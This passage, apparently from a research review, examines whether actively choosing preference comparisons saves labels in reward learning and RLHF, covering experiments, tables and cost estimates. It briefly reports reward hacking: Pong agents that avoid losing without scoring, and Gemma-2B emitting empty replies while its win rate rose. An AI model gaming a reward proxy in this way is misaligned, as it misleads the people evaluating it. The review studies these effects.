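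Liang and colleagues choose the pairs in a separate step, by how much the ensemble disagrees about which clip is better. The bonus adds unfamiliar behaviour to the pool, and this step can then filter out pairs whose uncertainties cancel.

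## Has choosing informative comparisons saved labels in practice?

Active selection has saved labels in some experiments, and in others it has made no difference or made results worse. A fair test compares a selection rule with random queries and changes nothing else. Researchers have run such tests since 2017, mostly with a program answering in place of a person.

### Early tests in simulated control

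Christiano and colleagues built active selection into their 2017 system. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had three reward networks predict the preferred clip in each pair, and asked about the pairs where the predictions varied most. To test this rule, they replaced it with random queries and left the rest of the system unchanged. In this test, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward gave 700 answers on each simulated robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game.

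On some tasks, the agents did better with random queries. Gleave and Irving reviewed the results in 2022 and wrote that selection helped on about three quarters of the tasks. Contractors answered the queries in the main experiments, but all of those runs used active selection, so we can't tell from them whether it helped when people gave the answers.

The timing of the queries also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so their rallies went on indefinitely.

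Shin and colleagues tested the selection of comparisons on fixed recordings of simulated robots and traffic. The learner picked pairs of clips from the recordings, and a program labeled each pair without error using the true reward. They then trained a policy on the same recordings with the learned reward. They chose to focus on five of their 16 tasks because policies trained there with a constant reward, or none, did clearly worse than with the true reward. On most of the other tasks, a policy could do almost as well with a useless reward model as with a perfect one.

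The table gives average scores over three runs on the five tasks. A policy trained on the true reward scores 100, and random behaviour scores 0.

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| Running cheetah | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
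| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Robot kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four of these five tasks, and on 14 of the 16 overall. According to the paper's discussion section, it beat them on all five, but random queries did best on merging traffic. When dropout supplied the samples, disagreement beat random queries on only one of the five tasks, and information gain didn't beat them on any. Three runs are too few to trust any single number, but the difference between ensembles and dropout is fairly consistent.

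The error-free answers probably made selection by disagreement look more effective than it would be with noisy answers, because disagreement ignores the size of the reward difference. A rater who followed the BTL model would answer many comparisons between responses with similar rewards almost at random.

### Tests with human answers

The most direct test with human labels on text found no saving. Gleave and Irving had about 93,000 recorded human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and let the learner see 4,096 of the answers. At each step, the learner drew 16 pairs at random and saw the answer for the highest-scoring pair. They tried three scores: the ensemble's Var(P), how close the predicted probability was to one half, and the highest reward under one randomly chosen ensemble member.

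None of the three methods predicted held-out human choices significantly better than random selection, though with only five runs each, a small saving could have gone unnoticed. The learner was also limited to existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving point out that newly written summaries might have made more informative ones.

They offer three possible reasons for the failure. The variance estimates may have been poor, the scores may have used them poorly, or the pairs may all have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have done much better than chance. In their follow-up test, the ensemble's variance was only weakly related to its errors, which supports the first reason but doesn't rule out the others.

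Shin and colleagues had a better result in a pilot study with six people, who each answered 100 random queries to teach an agent where to go in a maze. The learner then chose among the recorded answers. Ensemble disagreement again did best, scoring 122.6, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 134.6. But the participants all had the same well-defined goal, which should make their answers much more consistent than opinions about summaries.

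Active learning normally has a mixed record. Fitting a linear reward model under the BTL model is logistic regression, and *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) found that every selection method it tested did significantly worse than random selection on at least one real data set.

Selection can also work without any estimate of posterior variance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes reward models that judge each step of a solution to a maths problem, so the labels aren't comparisons. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers mostly selected solutions that it scored as convincing but that had wrong final answers, and a larger reward model labelled them. The researchers estimated that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as valuable as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

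### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

The largest measured saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma language model. A simulated rater answered the queries, with its answers drawn from the BTL model. The rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

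For each prompt, Gemma generates 16 replies, which form 120 pairs. An epistemic neural network with 100 ensemble members, each with its own random prior network, computes the choice probability P for every pair. The program sends the rater the pair with the largest Var(P), and updates both the reward model and Gemma after every 64 answers.

The researchers measured the win rate on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the rater's average probability of preferring the trained model's reply to the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full algorithm matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

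This saving has several sources, because the two algorithms differ in more than how they pick pairs. Asghari and colleagues compared four versions:

| Version | Which model writes the replies | When training happens | How the program picks a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the answers | At random |
| Periodic | A version renewed every 25,600 answers | From scratch after every 25,600 answers | At random |
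| Online | The current model | After every 64 answers | At random from 16 replies |
| Online with selection | The current model | After every 64 answers | Largest Var(P) among 16 replies |

The tenfold figure is for the last version relative to the first, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The win-rate curves of the two online versions show that selection brings a further improvement. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring "enormous gains", but they report the saving in labels only relative to offline training, so they don't quantify the share due to selection.

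Even the comparison between the two online versions doesn't fully isolate the effect of selection on the reward model. The version with selection has a larger reward head, although the researchers report that a larger head didn't help the other algorithms. More importantly, the program also trains Gemma directly on the chosen pair, so selection changes which replies the language model is trained on as well as what the reward model learns. A version that requested a label for the pair with the largest Var(P) but trained Gemma on a random pair would separate the two effects.

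Both online versions also include an "affirmative nudge". Training changes the probability of each reply in proportion to p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that this reply beats the other one. If p is 0.7 for the better reply, this value is +0.2 for that reply and −0.2 for the other. The nudge adds a small constant to both values. With a constant of 0.01, they become +0.21 and −0.19, so training raises the better reply's probability slightly more than it lowers the worse one's.

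Without the nudge, the win rate eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model avoided the collapse but gave a lower win rate. The nudge therefore helps explain the advantage over offline training, but not the difference between the two online versions.

One example suggests that selection may help by avoiding pairs of replies that give the same answer. The prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the smallest Var(P) was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." Suppose 12 of the 16 replies say "positive" and four say "neutral". A random pair would contain both answers 40% of the time, so avoiding duplicates would make a useful query 2.5 times as likely.

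Asghari and colleagues took these examples from the network before it had learned from any answers, when its heads still had random weights. The variance could therefore only reflect how differently the network represented the two replies. A simple rule that avoided pairs of near-duplicate replies might have achieved part of the saving, but they didn't test one.

### The projected thousandfold saving

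Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do as much for their algorithm as a billion would for offline training. They fitted a formula to each win-rate curve and extended it:

win rate = 1 − ½ × (n/a)^−b

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to each curve. Under this formula, doubling the number of labels always cuts the gap between the win rate and 100% by the same fraction.

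The experiments stopped at about 200,000 labels. The full algorithm's curve has to be extrapolated to five times that number to reach a million labels, but the offline curve has to be extrapolated to 5,000 times that number to reach a billion. Small errors in the fitted constants matter a lot when extrapolating that far.

The formula can't hold indefinitely either, because the average win rate has to level off below 100%. If the starting model already answers a simple question correctly, no reply can beat its answer every time. If the offline curve levels off first, no number of offline labels would match the full algorithm, and if the full algorithm's curve does, the saving could stop growing. The thousandfold saving, unlike the measured tenfold saving, therefore depends on neither curve levelling off too soon.

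Offline training is also a weak baseline at that scale, because it would use a billion comparisons of replies from a model that never improves. Periodic updating, which the researchers describe as a known improvement, would be a more realistic baseline.

### Active selection in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model itself defines an implicit reward, which is high for a reply that training has made much more probable than it is under a fixed reference model.

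Their selection rule first picks the prompts where the language model is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They used four models with up to seven billion weights and took labels from reward models or from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The table shows win rates against the model's starting version, averaged over three runs, for six of the 27 settings.

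| Data and source of labels | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Helpfulness, Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness, Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% |
| Harmlessness, Beaver reward model | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

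Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 settings. With GPT-5 as the judge, the actively trained model lost slightly more often than it won against the model it was trained from.

High win rates in this study can be misleading. In one example with the Beaver reward model, Gemma-2B ended up producing only empty replies while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also checked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Under two of the harmlessness judges, Gemma-2B lost about ten points of accuracy on average with random selection and almost none with active selection. They suggest that active selection may protect fragile models from collapse. But on general instructions with the Skywork reward model, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than nine points with either method.

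The study is good evidence against this rule. It provides little evidence about choosing pairs by information gain, because a large difference in implicit reward means that the model is already confident about the answer. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active strategy.

Their results therefore conflict with Google DeepMind's less than they seem. Their random baseline compares replies from the current model and updates the model as answers arrive. DeepMind's online version without selection works in much the same way, and it also did far better than offline training.

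### Other language-model results from 2026

Melikidze and colleagues report that their active pipeline needed as little as one sixth of the annotated data to match or beat fixed methods of building a data set. They got this result with rules that pair replies of very different quality, and these rules beat infomax.

Infomax may have been at a disadvantage because the version tested adds the uncertainties of the two rewards and ignores their covariance, as *RewardUQ* does. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a rule that used the actual Var(P) would have done.

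It is also unclear why large differences in quality helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues. One possible reason is that the first group chose among replies from 30 language models, while the second chose among samples from one model, where the largest difference may be small or mostly error.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty in another way, as an exploration bonus in online DPO, with a reward model as the rater. The bonus grows with the variance of Δ, computed from the last-layer formula without the slopes. After three rounds, the win rate on prompts like those in training was 74.1%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary online DPO and 73.2% for the best earlier exploration method. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of about half a point, so the gain is small.

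In a coding test, the labels came from running the programs on test cases. With the bonus, the model solved 62.5% of the easy problems and 18.8% of the medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% without it. Zhang and colleagues didn't select pairs for labelling from a larger set, so these results show only that uncertainty can guide training in other ways.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the variance estimate has the most experimental support as an explanation. Shin and colleagues held the score fixed and changed only the source of the samples. Selection usually helped when the samples came from ensembles and usually hurt when they came from dropout. In control experiments, Zhou and Biyik also found no gain from selection with dropout, but clear gains with some other approximations. Asghari and colleagues used 100 ensemble members with random prior networks, which should give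 better estimates than the ensembles Gleave and Irving used. But they didn't try a smaller or simpler ensemble, so we don't know how much of their label saving depends on the one they used. Liu and colleagues note that the quality of such approximations for deep reward models has not been fully studied.

The savings may depend just as much on the rater. DeepMind's simulated rater chooses according to the same model of human choice that the learner uses, has one fixed set of preferences, and also judges the final win rate. Zhou and Biyik's experiment with a crowd of people comes closest to testing the rater's effect directly. Selecting comparisons didn't help any of their five methods, though disagreement among the annotators may have hidden a benefit.

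In contrast, Zhao and Jun found that selecting comparisons with a rule that favours near-ties led to better predictions of recorded human choices than five other methods did, so selection can help even when the labels come from humans.

People may also be unreliable in ways that the BTL model doesn't allow for. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people give uncertain answers both when two items are nearly identical and when they have almost nothing in common. Under the BTL model, a comparison's difficulty depends only on the size of Δ, so a learner that relies on the model could overestimate how informative it is to compare, say, a poem with a table of figures. Nadagouda and colleagues instead use a response model that accounts for both kinds of unreliable comparison.

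When annotators differ, a learner could choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Liu and colleagues describe a method that uses D-optimal design to choose reply pairs and annotators together.

Oh and colleagues instead favour the explanation that modern language models have already learned so much that random pairs of their replies are informative enough. This is conjecture, because they didn't vary the pool of replies. Model size alone can't be the reason, since selection still helped DeepMind's Gemma model, which was larger than any of theirs.

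The evidence that the pool itself matters is stronger. Zhang and colleagues compared two sources of replies while keeping their bonus. On general prompts, the average reward was 0.21 when both replies came from the current model, and −2.63 when one came from the previous version and the other from the starting model. That difference of 2.84 is about four times the gain from the bonus, which raised the average reward by only about 0.7 over ordinary online DPO.

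### Repeated questions in a batch

Labelling teams usually answer queries in batches, and the highest-scoring queries in a batch may all test the same preference. If the learner's estimate of whether people like bullet points is uncertain, every pair that differs in bullet points gets a high score. The first few answers may resolve this uncertainty, but the annotators still have to answer the rest.

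The normal approximation shows how much this can cost. Suppose each of 64 queries has a reward difference with mean 0 and variance 1. If the 64 differences are independent, the answers yield

64 × ½ ln(1 + 0.25) = 7.1 nats

If all the queries have the same Δ, they yield only

½ ln(1 + 64 × 0.25) = 1.4 nats

Each query has the same individual score in both cases. A learner that adds up the scores would expect 7.1 nats from either batch.

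The remedy is to calculate the information in the whole batch. This is impossible to do exactly for large batches, because 64 yes/no answers have about 18 billion billion possible combinations. So learners either add queries one at a time, estimating how much information each one adds beyond those already in the batch, or use a normal approximation.

Experiments give only indirect evidence about how often repetition makes selection less effective. Shen, Sun and Ton found that D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches. Less repetition could explain this, but so could more frequent updates of the reward model. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the model trained on the largest actively selected data set, with 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. The researchers attributed this to a lack of diversity but didn't test that directly.

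To measure how concentrated their comparisons were, Zhang and colleagues represented each pair by 512 numbers and found the directions in which the pairs varied most. The top ten directions accounted for 69% of the variation with ordinary online DPO and 59% with their bonus. Broader coverage came with slightly better performance, but the experiment can't show that one caused the other.

Repetition probably doesn't explain Gleave and Irving's result, because their learner chose each query from only 16 random pairs. DeepMind's program asked only one question about each prompt, which avoided the most obvious repetition. But questions about two different prompts can still test the same preference, and the Var(P) rule cannot detect this.

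### When selection is worth its cost

Selection saves money only if the labels it avoids cost more than the computing it needs. Suppose random selection needs f times as many labels as active selection to reach the same result. If a label costs L and choosing it costs an extra S, active selection is cheaper when

S < (f − 1) × L

This ignores differences in the cost of training.

Oh and colleagues report that active selection takes 181 seconds per query on an Nvidia H200 chip, including the model update, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. If the chip costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents.

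Whether 14 cents per query is a lot depends on how much a label costs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per comparison. At that price, selection at 14 cents per query would have to reduce the number of labels by a factor of about 21 to break even. Christiano and colleagues estimated the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25 and concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns.

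Comparing texts takes longer. Gleave and Irving assumed five minutes per comparison, so 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work. At $15 an hour, each answer costs $1.25, and choosing informative comparisons would pay for itself if random selection needed just 12% more labels. For comparisons that only doctors or lawyers can make, an even smaller saving in labels would cover the cost.

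The amount of computing required also depends heavily on the method. Scoring the pairs should add little to DeepMind's method, because its ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of weights and its online version without selection already writes 16 replies per prompt. However, Asghari and colleagues don't report running times. Nadagouda and colleagues avoid scoring a large pool by constructing the most informative query directly, which they do by maximising a measure based on information gain. Two variants handle cases where the learner has to choose from existing items. They tested the method on artificial preferences, text summaries and the tuning of a simulated mobile robot.
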